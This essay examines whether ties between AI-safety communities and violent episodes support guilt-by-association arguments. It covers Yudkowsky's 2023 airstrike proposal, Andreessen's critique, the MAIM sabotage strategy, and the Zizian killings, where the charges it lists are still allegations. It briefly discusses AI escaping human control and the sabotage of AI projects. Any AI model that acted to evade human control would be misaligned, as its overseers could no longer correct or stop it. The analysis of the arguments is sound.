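# Guilt by association: linking AI-risk communities to violent rhetoric and fringe groups

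## The groups involved and the argument that links them

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many people in the field worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Since 2023, critics, officials and journalists have linked these people to calls for force and to violence. Four episodes come up repeatedly: a 2023 TIME article about strikes on data centers, a series of killings linked to a small group known as the Zizians, a lockdown at OpenAI's San Francisco offices in November 2025, and an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Whether these episodes are evidence about the wider field depends on who had ties to whom and what those ties could prove.

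### Who gets linked

Technical AI safety researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to detect when they don't. They run experiments, study how models work internally and write papers, none of which requires joining a movement. Many work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at universities, nonprofits and government institutes.

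The rationalist community grew around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong, the forum he created. Its members want to reason with fewer biases, and the encyclopedia article *Rationalist community* lists preventing an AI catastrophe as one of their main interests. The community is most concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many members share houses. Its core organizations there include the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does research on AI safety. The Zizians began as a splinter group from this community.

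Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. It is a large funder of AI safety work, but it also funds work on global health and animal welfare, so a person can be a committed effective altruist and have no particular view about AI.

PauseAI and Stop AI are protest groups. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman's (2026) profile of both for Fortune, Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023 to seek a halt to the most advanced AI development. PauseAI has many local chapters, and Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, leads a separate organization, PauseAI US. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024 after Elmore, by her account, expelled them from PauseAI for wanting to break the law in protest.

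### What they share and what they don't

Rationalists and effective altruists overlap heavily. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an essay by a critic of both movements, quotes the newsletter writer David Morris, who describes them as a Venn diagram that is close to a single circle. It also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who attributes the overlap to the two groups living near each other in the Bay Area and in Oxford, and to rationalists pitching AI to effective altruists as a cause for their charity. Morris surely overstates the overlap. As *Rationalist community* notes, some rationalists do not count themselves as effective altruists, and some effective altruists do not count themselves as rationalists, and a donor who cares only about global health is hard to place in both groups.

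Shared funding links the field more closely than membership does. Freethink credits three donors with funding hundreds of organizations devoted to existential risk from AI. They are the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The count is the critic's own, but few dispute the general picture. Effective altruists fund only a small portion of the world's charities, but AI safety is one of the few niches where their share is large. A researcher may therefore live on a grant from effective altruists without being one. *Rationalist community* also lists Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, whom nobody would call opponents of AI, among those who gave to rationalist institutions or backed rationalist figures.

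PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose March 2023 open letter also inspired the group's name. Goldman reports no comparable funder for Stop AI, whose founders came from PauseAI. Both protest groups run online forums that strangers can join. The man accused of the April 2026 attack had joined a forum run by each group, but both say he was never a member.

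Relations between the protesters and the technical researchers are partly hostile. Stop AI demonstrates at the offices of frontier labs, and Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic, which employs many safety researchers. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, claimed in November 2024 that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Freethink reprints his list, which includes Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind who posted on LessWrong early on, and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who attended a rationalist workshop in 2015. Habryka has an interest in making his forum look important, but if his claim is even partly right, the same network reaches both the protesters and the labs' leaders.

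### Why the field depends on collaboration

A safety researcher who works alone can do rather little. To learn why a commercial model gave an answer, a researcher may need access to its internal parameters, an unreleased version, or a version without the usual safeguards. For the leading commercial models, only the company can grant that access. Researchers also need the company's staff, who know how they trained the model and would have to put any fix into the product.

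Officials matter because some safety measures work only if every company adopts them, and an official proposing such a rule has to trust the people supplying the evidence. Universities provide students, peer review and some independence from the labs. Funders pay for all this, and recruits have to choose AI safety over better-known careers. Any of these partners can decline without giving a reason, as when a professor doesn't reply or a graduate student picks another topic. That makes the harm from a bad reputation hard to measure, and it means that a damaging association can do harm without anybody defending it openly. Sociologists call the loss of standing that comes from a connection with someone discredited stigma by association.

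The protest groups already report something like this. Elmore told Goldman that she was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking her about the attack on Altman's home. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, described members who worried about becoming too associated with it. These are the groups' own accounts, given within days of the attack, and neither woman named a partner who had cut ties.

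### How logicians treat guilt by association

Guilt by association means judging a person, group or idea by the conduct of others connected with it, without showing that the connection bears on the judgment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it as a version of the ad hominem argument, which attacks the speaker instead of the speaker's reasoning. Its example, from the early Cold War, is the argument that Secretary of State Dean Acheson must be soft on communism because he invites so many liberals to his cocktail parties. Acheson might really have invited them, and Excelsior OWL's *Guilt by Association Fallacy*, a college writing guide, notes that the association in such arguments can be real. But the argument doesn't connect the parties to his policy, which was in fact strongly anti-communist.

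In its basic form, the argument is that A is violent and fears AI, B also fears AI, and therefore B is violent, or at least suspect. The conclusion doesn't follow, because B could fear AI without being violent. Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies*, a logic text, gives a courtroom example. When a judge reminded the lawyer Benjamin Butler that the witness he was bullying was a Harvard professor, Butler replied that he knew it, and that "we hanged one of them the other day."

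A less obvious version of the argument reverses a statistic. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, Walton (2010), a philosopher of argument, discusses a New York chef who backed a boycott of Canadian snow crab as a way to stop the seal hunt, on the ground that most seal hunters also fish for crab. Walton considers this guilt by association and calls it questionable at the least. Even if the chef was right about the seal hunters, very few crab fishermen might hunt seals. Similarly, it could be true that most people who attack AI companies fear AI, and also that almost nobody who fears AI attacks anything.

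Arguments from a person's connections are sometimes reasonable, though. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, imagine Wilma, who argues that reports about acid rain are exaggerated but doesn't mention that she sits on the board of a coal company. Bob points this out. Krabbe and Walton think this is useful because it shifts a burden of presumption onto Wilma, who must now give her listeners a better reason than her word. But she must be able to meet that burden, for instance by citing an independent investigation. If nothing she could say would count, Bob has "poisoned the well" and shut down the discussion.

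That gives a fair standard for critics of AI safety. Freethink wants reporters to ask who is issuing each warning about AI, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. These are Bob's questions, and they are reasonable if the people asking them are willing to accept good answers. A harder case is what Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman about Elmore: "She's never advocating violence, but is raising the stakes about doom." If Elmore's record of opposing violence is not an adequate reply, it is unclear how she could reply except by no longer warning people.

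Guilt by association is weak as logic, but Schaden (2017), in *Rational Interaction and the Pragmatics of the Slippery Slope*, offers a linguist's explanation of why people use it. He thinks that a speaker who ties an opponent to some bogeyman is usually performing for an audience, and wants that audience to stop treating the opponent as someone entitled to argue. The tactic relies on the threat of ostracism, and works best when few people hold the stigmatized opinion. When many in the audience hold it, they know that they are not bogeymen themselves, and may conclude that the speaker had no better argument. On this account, damaging collaboration is close to being the purpose of the tactic. It can deter a lab manager or an official who finds the argument unconvincing but would prefer not to be seen with the stigmatized group.

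### Four claims that an association can serve

People who bring up a violent believer in AI risk may mean any of four claims, and they often do not say which. I will call these the truth, causal, responsibility and risk claims.

The truth claim holds that the ideas are false because a violent person believed them. Of the four claims, only this one is always a fallacy. Whether an advanced AI system could escape human control depends on how such systems work and how good the controls are. A murderer's belief in the danger is no evidence against it, and showing that the ideas are false would take an argument about AI. Walton distinguishes rejecting a conclusion outright from giving less weight to someone's word for it. The second can be reasonable, because much of the public takes experts' estimates of AI risk on trust, which makes an expert's honesty and judgment relevant. Scientific American's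 *Character Attacks* suggests asking how pertinent a person's group affiliation is to the claim or to their expertise. A crime by a stranger who read the same forum seems to have almost no bearing on either.

The causal claim is that the ideas led to the violence, which may well be true in a given case. Supporting it takes evidence about the attacker: what they read and wrote beforehand, what reason they gave, when their plans took shape, and whether a personal quarrel, a mental illness or some other ideology explains the act as well or better. Ideally, there would also be evidence of what the person would have done without the ideas, but there usually isn't. Inferring the cause only from the fact that the attack came after the alarm is the post hoc fallacy. Weiss-Blatt makes a causal claim when she tells Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize "young, anxious followers" even without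 any call for violence. That mechanism is plausible, but showing that it operated in a particular person requires further evidence.

Contributing to a harm is not enough to make someone responsible for it. If a newspaper truthfully reports that a factory is poisoning a river and a reader then assaults the owner, the article was a cause of the assault, but few people would blame the newspaper. Blaming a movement requires showing that its people urged violence, excused it, knew of a plan and kept quiet, or were careless in a way whose result they could have foreseen. It also requires saying who "the movement" is. PauseAI has leaders and rules, and LessWrong has moderators, but "people who worry about AI" have no one who could have acted differently on their behalf. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that ignoring such groups' concerns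 can feed resentment and, at the margins, extreme behavior, but he thought it wrong to blame violence on the groups' mere existence.

The risk claim holds that members are more dangerous than other people. To support it, a critic has to compare rates, which requires knowing how many members there are, how many of them have committed attacks, and the same two figures for a comparison group of similar age and sex. The number of members is hard to establish because the rationalist community has no agreed border and anyone can post on a public forum. A critic who widens the definition of "member" to include an attacker also has to count all the harmless people the wider definition includes. The Prindle Institute, an ethics center, published a piece on doping suspicions about a Russian Olympic swimmer that allows one exception to the rule against guilt by association, when the association is itself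 evidence. A real difference in rates would be evidence of that kind, and its strength could be calculated from the figures.

### An example with invented numbers

To use invented figures, suppose that 1 in 1,000,000 of the general public commits a political attack in some period, and that 1 in 10,000 members of a certain movement does. A member is then about a hundred times as likely to commit an attack as someone in the general public, so the risk claim is true and a security guard would be right to take an interest. But a lab that refused to work with any members would turn away 9,999 harmless people for each attacker it avoided. The calculation also has no bearing on whether the members' beliefs are true.

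This is easy to forget because we hear about the attackers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related error, the prosecutor's fallacy. A hair from a crime scene matches the suspect's, and only 1 person in 2,000 would match, so the prosecutor concludes that the chance of innocence is 1 in 2,000. But if 6 million people could have committed the crime, about 3,000 of them would match, and the suspect is just one of those. Likewise, even if every person who attacked an AI company belonged to the invented movement, the share of members who attack would still be 1 in 10,000.

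A second problem is where the rates come from. Suppose the movement has 20,000 members and one of them commits an attack. The observed rate is 1 in 20,000, fifty times the public's. But suppose the members are no more dangerous than anyone else. A group of that size would still have about a 2% chance of producing an attacker. If the country contains fifty movements of the same size, we should expect about one of them to produce an attacker by chance, and reporters will write about that one. Its members will look fifty times as dangerous as the public even though they are no more dangerous.

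A second, independent attack from the same movement would be much harder to explain by chance. On these figures, the chance that any given movement would produce two or more attackers is about 1 in 5,000, and the chance that at least one of the fifty would is about 1%. Repeated cases therefore strengthen the risk claim, but only if they are independent and come from the same movement. So it matters a great deal whether the Zizians, a cofounder of Stop AI and the man accused of attacking Altman's home belong to one movement, to three, or in some cases to none.

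### The questions for each case

The closeness of the tie matters. Founding a group is the closest tie, followed by rank-and-file membership, posting on a public forum, and only reading a book. Dates matter too, since a person may have left or been expelled before the act.

Someone can believe that AI will end the world and still kill over money or an old grudge, so the belief alone doesn't prove that AI was the motive. The best evidence of motive is what the person wrote or said before the act and, in criminal cases, what a court has accepted.

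A group's conduct before the event is better evidence of whether it encouraged or opposed violence than its statements afterward. Almost any organization will publicly disavow the act or the person once the police are involved, because refusing would be foolish. A standing rule against violence is stronger evidence, and so is an expulsion that the group carried out when nobody was watching, even though it lost members as a result.

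It also matters whether the critic applies the same test to others. If a history with LessWrong taints a safety researcher, then on Habryka's account it also taints much of the AI industry's leadership. Reichstadter's history provides another check. Before he cofounded Stop AI, he protested for abortion rights, and in 2022 he climbed a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. Anyone who holds all of AI safety answerable for his protests at OpenAI should be ready to say whether the abortion-rights movement is answerable for the climb.

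## The 2023 TIME article on striking data centers

The TIME article is the earliest of the four cases and the most closely tied to the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote it, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the rationalist community grew out of his writing. It is also the least violent case. There were no victims, and the dispute is over whether he called for violence in an opinion article.

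### What Yudkowsky proposed

On March 29, 2023, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), which TIME published the same day, Yudkowsky explained that he hadn't signed because the letter asked for too little. He expected that a superhumanly intelligent AI, built under anything like current conditions, would kill everyone. He argued that making such a system safe could easily take thirty years, about half the time between the first idea of AI and the systems of 2023, and far longer than the proposed pause. Researchers would also have to succeed the first time, he argued, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

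Yudkowsky therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that create AI models. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the specialized chips used for training. They would also track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. The cap would have to fall as training became more efficient. If researchers learned to train the same model with half the computation, governments would have to halve the cap to prevent the training of more capable models. Yudkowsky allowed no exceptions for governments or militaries. He might have made one for systems trained only to solve problems in biology, and not on text from the internet, but he said he would drop it immediately if it complicated matters.

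A country that did this alone would mostly drive the work abroad, so the plan needed agreements among many countries. The disputed passages are about what those countries should do when another country does not join.

### The two disputed passages

In the first passage, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which intelligence services discover a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster. He wrote that governments should then fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

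Yudkowsky is addressing governments. A private reader has no intelligence service or air force, and the article gives such a reader nothing to attack. The strikes he proposes would come only after an agreement exists and a country builds a cluster anyway. No such agreement existed in 2023, so the article didn't identify any building to bomb at the time. He asks governments to be willing to strike. Ideally the threat would stop anyone from building the cluster, and no strike would take place. But a threat deters people only if they believe it, so a government that took his advice would have to be prepared to carry it out.

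In the first half of Yudkowsky's sentence, the main case is a country whose only offense is building something that other countries agreed not to build. He describes this as violating the moratorium, though the country never accepted one. The word "rogue" led some sympathetic readers to think instead of a terrorist cell or a reckless company hiding from its own government, which would make the strike sound like police work.

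In the second passage, he wants diplomats to make explicit that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange" and that nuclear-armed allies are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. He does not propose that the allies launch nuclear weapons. However, he doesn't quantify "some risk", and given his ranking he would presumably tolerate a good deal of it, so readers who were alarmed by the passage had not necessarily misread it.

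### How the proposal changed in retelling

Futurism, a technology news site, reported in its headline that an expert was calling for "bombing data centers to stop rise of AI." The Lifeboat Foundation's *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers* is a repost that keeps the headline. Because the headline left out the treaty and the country outside it, a reader could easily suppose that he wanted existing data centers bombed, and soon. The article itself was fairer and quoted the airstrike sentence with its condition. But Futurism also wrote, in its own words, that he wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase that covers sabotage by private citizens as easily as enforcement by states. Elsewhere it made the proposal sound milder than it was by describing the strikes as a punishment for anyone who violated the new rules, when the bombs could fall on a country that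 had never agreed to any rules.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* has a headline that sounds worse but is easier to defend. Yudkowsky considered extinction by AI worse than nuclear war, and he thought that developing advanced AI under current conditions would lead to extinction. But Vice reported that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching AI, then quoted the passage in question, which contains no such threat. It also misreported his proposed cap on computing power as a cap on "power draw", which refers to electricity, a mistake that suggests haste more than malice.

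Other outlets did better in the same amount of space. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, put Yudkowsky's conditional wording about a "rogue data center" in its headline, along with his proposed ban on large GPU clusters. Business Insider led with his call to shut everything down and his complaint that the open letter didn't go far enough.

The day after the article appeared, a reporter raised it at the White House, according to a transcript archived by the American Presidency Project. He first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the open letter's signers wanted. He then told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was predicting that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The transcript records laughter. Jean-Pierre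 replied that there was a "comprehensive process in place", and after a few more exchanges thanked him for the drama.

Nobody in that exchange mentioned airstrikes or nuclear war. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies the reporter as Fox correspondent Peter Doocy and quotes Yudkowsky's call for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium, but it also omits how he proposed to enforce it. Asher (2023) covered the exchange for the Independent under the headline *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks...*.

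At the White House press briefing, the most official setting the article reached, people laughed at the prediction of extinction, which every version of the argument contains. Some of them may only have been laughing at Doocy's delivery, which Jean-Pierre remarked on. Still, the laughter counts somewhat against the view, common among Yudkowsky's critics inside AI safety, that the airstrike line lost the field a respectful hearing.

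### Andreessen's version

Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 through his venture capital firm, a16z, which invests in AI companies. He borrows names from the campaign for Prohibition to divide the people warning about AI into "Baptists", who are sincere, and "Bootleggers", who profit from the regulation they ask for. He writes that the Baptists want restrictions ranging from a ban on AI development to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war."

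Andreessen does not mention Yudkowsky or the treaty in this passage. In the TIME article, nuclear war was a risk that governments should accept, but Andreessen presents it as something that people are arguing for. Later in the essay, he adds bracketed comments to an encyclopedia definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming total transformation of society, and there he describes the proposal as "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI." Yudkowsky had by then publicly denied proposing nuclear strikes.

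Andreessen and Haldar also attribute Yudkowsky's conditional proposal to a whole group. Andreessen writes that the position of the Baptists, the people sincerely worried about extinction, "is already calling for physical violence". *AI doomers will doom us*, by Haldar, opens by saying that doomers are everywhere and "want to start blowing up stuff." This is guilt by association, and the facts contradict it. The open letter's signers had asked for a six-month pause, and Yudkowsky wrote his article because he disagreed with them. Even on the forums where he had the most admirers, some readers thought his proposal sensible and others thought it insane.

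Andreessen's case against the extinction argument doesn't depend on the charge of violence. He says AI is mathematics and code, with no more desire to kill anyone than a toaster has, and he argues that the people predicting disaster cannot name a test that would prove them wrong. He uses the charge of violence as an excuse to question his opponents' motives, which he says he would normally avoid doing.

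He makes three claims: some builders of AI exaggerate its dangers to make their own work look important, professional safety experts are "paid to be doomers", and AI risk has turned into a cult. In the passage on cults, he mentions the Manson Family and the Peoples Temple and says that cults find it hard to avoid violence. That is a claim about risk, but he supports it only with a resemblance and gives no rates of violence. His question about who pays the experts is reasonable, but it applies just as well to an investor in AI.

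Andreessen's intended audience may explain the tone of his essay. He told the podcast Stratechery that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, Fortune). Lawmakers deciding whose advice to take on AI are the kind of audience Schaden describes in his account of guilt by association.

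### Yudkowsky's clarification

Yudkowsky answered his critics in long posts on Twitter. He said he had meant exactly what he wrote about nuclear weapons. If a country outside the agreement builds a data center that might kill everyone, he argued, the allies should be willing to destroy the data center with conventional weapons, even if that country has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them in response. He described the risk of a nuclear exchange as the risk that the other side would start one, and he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

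He also explained why he had spelled this out instead of calling for a treaty and leaving the enforcement vague. Countries that are vague about what they will fight over can stumble into war, and he believed that both world wars had started this way. If Russia thinks a nuclear threat will protect its data center, but the allies have privately decided to bomb it regardless, the situation is much more dangerous than if both sides know in advance what will happen. This seems right to me as a point about deterrence, although it assumes that the allies have correctly judged which data centers are worth a war.

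On the word "violence", he argued that all law ultimately rests on force, since people who defy a law go to jail and the police may shoot those who resist. Supporting a tax isn't usually called advocating violence, and he thought critics who accused him of it were punishing him for being frank about what enforcing his proposal could involve. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force, while granting that lawful force can be wrong and unlawful force occasionally right.

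Yudkowsky thinks threatening force is not very different morally from using it, even when the threat succeeds. He therefore accepts responsibility for the threatened airstrikes as well as the treaty, and does not use the easiest defense, that a threat nobody expects to carry out is harmless.

### The countries that never signed

The comparison with law enforcement fails for countries that refuse to sign the treaty. A citizen who breaks a law lives under the government that made it, and a country that joins a treaty consents to its terms, including any penalties. Most arms agreements bind only the countries that sign them, but the strikes Yudkowsky proposed would also fall on countries that had refused. To those countries, the treaty would be a threat by foreign powers to bomb them if they built certain computers.

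One critic gave the example of Uganda training an AI to look for a cure for a disease afflicting its people. Foreigners with whom it had no agreement would order it to stop, and bomb the project if it refused. Yudkowsky's possible exception for biology might cover that case, but he had said he was willing to give up the exception. Because the cap on computing power would keep falling, a cluster that was legal one year could also become a target a few years later, even if no chips were added.

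Yudkowsky conceded the main point, agreeing that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that it would be "extraordinary" for an alliance to declare that it will strike a country that had not signed. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. He said he did not expect any government to adopt his plan. He had spent twenty years trying to create better options and thought this was what remained.

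Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq is a precedent for striking a facility in another country without its consent. Israel also bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and neither strike led directly to a war. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so we can learn little from these cases about a strike on Russia or China, the possibility that frightened readers most.

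The best defense of striking a non-signatory is an analogy. Suppose a country were developing a virus that kills everyone it infects, insisted that the virus was under control, and ignored other countries' pleas to stop. Many people would accept an attack on the laboratory once diplomacy had failed, regardless of which treaties the country had signed. If a large training run is as dangerous as that, the missing signature matters much less. Most governments in 2023 didn't believe it was, and the disagreement over the airstrikes is largely about how dangerous such training runs are.

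### State force, private violence and the risk of war

"Calling for violence" runs together three different accusations, and the article does badly on some of them and well on others.

If the phrase means encouraging private people to attack AI companies, the accusation is false. The plan depends on governments acting openly and together, and attacks such as arson do nothing to bring that about. Yudkowsky argued against private violence at length in a 2026 essay, but critics still brought up the TIME article again after the attack on Altman's home that April.

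The accusation is true if it means that Yudkowsky advocated force by states, and some of his defenders have been too quick to deny it. They say he only proposed a treaty with enforcement, but an airstrike on another country is an act of war. He wanted governments to be prepared to bomb data centers in countries that defied a worldwide ban. An accurate headline saying this would have been about as long as Futurism's and would still have shocked people.

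The third accusation, that the plan could start a nuclear war, is the critics' strongest. Vice argued that an airstrike by the United States or China on the other's territory would certainly start a war. That may be too confident, but Yudkowsky accepted that the risk was real. He and his critics disagree about whether it is worth running, which depends on numbers that people rarely state.

Suppose, for illustration, that a strike on a data center has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 4 billion people, half the world. The expected number of deaths from the strike is 400 million. If the data center has a 20% chance of killing all 8 billion people, leaving it alone means 1.6 billion expected deaths, and the strike looks justified. If the chance is 1%, leaving it alone means 80 million expected deaths, and the strike is a terrible idea. With these figures, the expected deaths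 are equal when the data center has a 5% chance of killing everyone.

The percentage in that sum is the danger from one particular data center, not from AI in general, which is what people usually mean when they give their odds of doom. Someone could consistently put the risk of extinction from AI this century above 10% and the risk from any single system built in the next five years below 1%. That person would be very worried about AI and should still oppose the airstrike. The sum also favors Yudkowsky's case by assuming that a strike ends the danger. If the country rebuilds underground in two years, the allies will have risked nuclear war and only delayed the danger.

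Haldar blames the proposal on longtermism, the view that we owe a great deal to the people who could live in the far future. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10^58 minds could exist one day, a number so large that almost any sacrifice now looks small beside it. This would be a serious objection to an argument that used the number, but the TIME article doesn't need it, because Yudkowsky was writing about people already alive, including his young daughter. The argument's weak point is his near certainty that a data center will kill 8 billion people, but anyone who shares that near certainty can justify the strike without counting future people.

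Haldar's objection about surveillance is stronger. To enforce the cap, governments would have to inspect every data center and require chips that report on their owners. They would also have to monitor chip factories, perhaps down to unexplained uses of electricity. Haldar exaggerates when he predicts the end of encryption, but the surveillance would affect everybody every day, even if no country ever defied the ban. Yudkowsky wrote "track all GPUs sold" and did not discuss what that would involve.

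Yudkowsky also said little about what might happen between discovering a cluster and bombing it. His later posts mention sanctions, and his phrase "be willing to" allows for them, but the article includes no sequence of steps or procedure for checking whether the intelligence is right. Many readers noticed only the airstrike because it was the only means of enforcement he described.

### The reception of "Superintelligence Strategy"

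Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also discussed attacks on data centers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state whose rival is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly everything. The state has a reason to stop the project because the rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, or keep control and use it to dominate the others. They also think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so each power should expect the others to wreck any attempt at dominance, and should hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained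 the nuclear powers. The sabotage ranges from covert cyberattacks to "potential kinetic strikes on datacenters", where "kinetic" means physical.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes MAIM as the situation that the AI powers are already in. But it also recommends ways to maintain it, such as making clear in advance which responses follow which provocations, and building data centers far from cities. Its summary lists "targeted disruption" of dangerous projects among the things states can do to protect themselves. The paper also mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. This is a closer parallel to a strike on a great power than Osirak, but the United States did not attack.

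Scholars have treated MAIM as an ordinary strategic proposal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes a "Threat of Sabotage" regime among the possible futures, suggests that it may be the default, and describes an escalation from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents MAIM as an alternative to an AI race, but raises the same worry that readers had about the TIME article. If AI projects become well defended against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles is left, and a state that fires them at a rival's data center risks nuclear escalation. The paper also points out that better algorithms and training spread over many sites may eventually make big data centers unnecessary, which would leave no obvious target and is a problem for Yudkowsky's plan too. Neither paper accuses Hendrycks, Schmidt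 and Wang of calling for violence.

In an online discussion of the paper, someone who works in Washington policy was puzzled that AI safety people treated mentioning military options as a gaffe, since in Washington the gaffe would be to rule them out. Another participant replied that people had tried to persuade him that Yudkowsky's mention of force was one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy, citing opponents' mockery on Twitter as evidence. If this one person's recollection is accurate, the ridicule changed what people in the field were willing to say, including people who privately thought military force could be appropriate.

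The comparison does show that an author can discuss bombing data centers and still be taken seriously. A former chief executive of Google has discussed it too, so anyone who treats the subject itself as the mark of a cult would have to apply that label to him as well.

The difference in reception is much weaker evidence that critics were biased against Yudkowsky or the rationalists, because the proposals differ in ways that could explain it. Yudkowsky wanted to stop all large training runs everywhere, while Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep building AI and compete with it. They presented physical attack as the most extreme of several measures, and he described nothing milder. They also described preventive strikes as something frightened states might do anyway. Yudkowsky ranked preventing AI extinction above preventing nuclear war, and he did so in a magazine for the general public,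 in an article where he also wrote about whether his daughter would live to grow up. By 2025, officials were also more used to treating AI as a national security issue. The responses differ in kind too, since journalists wrote the first set within days and academics wrote the second over months.

"Superintelligence Strategy" is in one respect more permissive about force than the TIME article. Yudkowsky wanted a coalition and an agreement before any bombing. Under MAIM, a single state can decide that a rival's project is destabilizing and sabotage it, even though the rival has signed no agreement. The most damaging objection to the TIME article therefore applies at least as strongly to the later proposal.

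## The Zizian killings and their coverage as an AI-safety story

Investigators have linked six violent deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont between November 2022 and January 2025 to a small group around Ziz LaSota. LaSota, a computer engineering graduate from Alaska, had moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the rationalists and effective altruists, and she spent a few years among them.

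Police and journalists call the circle the Zizians. An anonymous rationalist coined the name in a post warning others about them, and no other name has caught on. The people in the circle don't use it, and they deny having a clear leader or even being a group. LaSota's lawyers have told a court that she avoids the word and that she and her friends have not formed a cult, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Member of cultlike Zizians group charged in the killings of her parents* (2026), an Associated Press story.

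As of December 2026 there is no reported conviction for any of the killings, so who did what is still a matter of allegation.

### The six deaths

LaSota and her friends lived for a time on boats, partly because Bay Area housing was expensive. Curtis Lind, who kept a boat in the same harbor, let them move onto a lot he owned in Vallejo, where they lived in trailers and converted box trucks. During the pandemic some of them allegedly stopped paying rent, and Lind sued. Lind, who was 80, said a group of people attacked him there on November 15, 2022. He was blinded in one eye but survived, and he shot two of those involved, killing Emma Borhanian, a 31-year-old member of LaSota's circle.

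Six weeks later, on New Year's Eve, Richard and Rita Zajko, aged 72 and 69, died of gunshot wounds at their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania. It was the thirtieth birthday of their daughter Michelle, who had fallen out with them that year and, prosecutors say, begun associating with the Zizians. Law&Crime's *Mom trying to 'bury the hatchet' with daughter gunned down* reports that Rita texted Michelle that day to say she was sorry for the rift, and that Michelle did not reply.

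The next death came two years later, on January 17, 2025, when someone fatally stabbed Lind outside his property in Vallejo. He was going to be an important witness against the people accused of attacking him in 2022, and the killer allegedly wanted to stop him from testifying.

Three days later, Border Patrol agents stopped a car in Coventry, Vermont, carrying Teresa Youngblut and Ophelia Bauckholt, a German former trader named in court records as Felix. Prosecutors say that Youngblut got out and fired at the agents without warning, and that Bauckholt tried to draw a gun. Agent David Maland and Bauckholt died, and Youngblut was wounded.

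Youngblut's lawyers dispute the officers' account of the stop that led to the shooting. Officers had said they stopped the car for an immigration inspection because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) covers a July 2026 motion in which the public defender Steven Barth wrote that agents already knew the visa was valid. He said they decided more than thirty minutes into the stop, before the shooting, to remove the pair by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling". Barth's account doesn't settle who fired first. But in both accounts the agents chose the time and place, which makes it hard to see the shooting as an attack planned against Maland.

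### Where the court cases stand

| Event | Accused | Main charges | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Lind and death of Borhanian, November 2022 | Two of the alleged attackers | Murder of Borhanian | Trial due to start in January 2027 |
| Deaths of Richard and Rita Zajko, December 2022 | Michelle Zajko | Murder, conspiracy, burglary | Charges filed in June 2026; she denies the killings |
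| Killing of Lind, January 2025 | A data scientist, then 22 | Murder | Untried in February 2026; no outcome reported since |
| Killing of Maland, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut | Murder, with prosecutors seeking the death penalty | Not guilty plea; still at the pretrial stage |
| Purchase of guns found in Vermont | Michelle Zajko | Lying to a gun dealer | No reported progress since the complaint |
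| Arrests in Maryland, February 2025 | LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank | State gun, drug and trespassing charges | Not guilty pleas; reportedly suspended in August 2026 |
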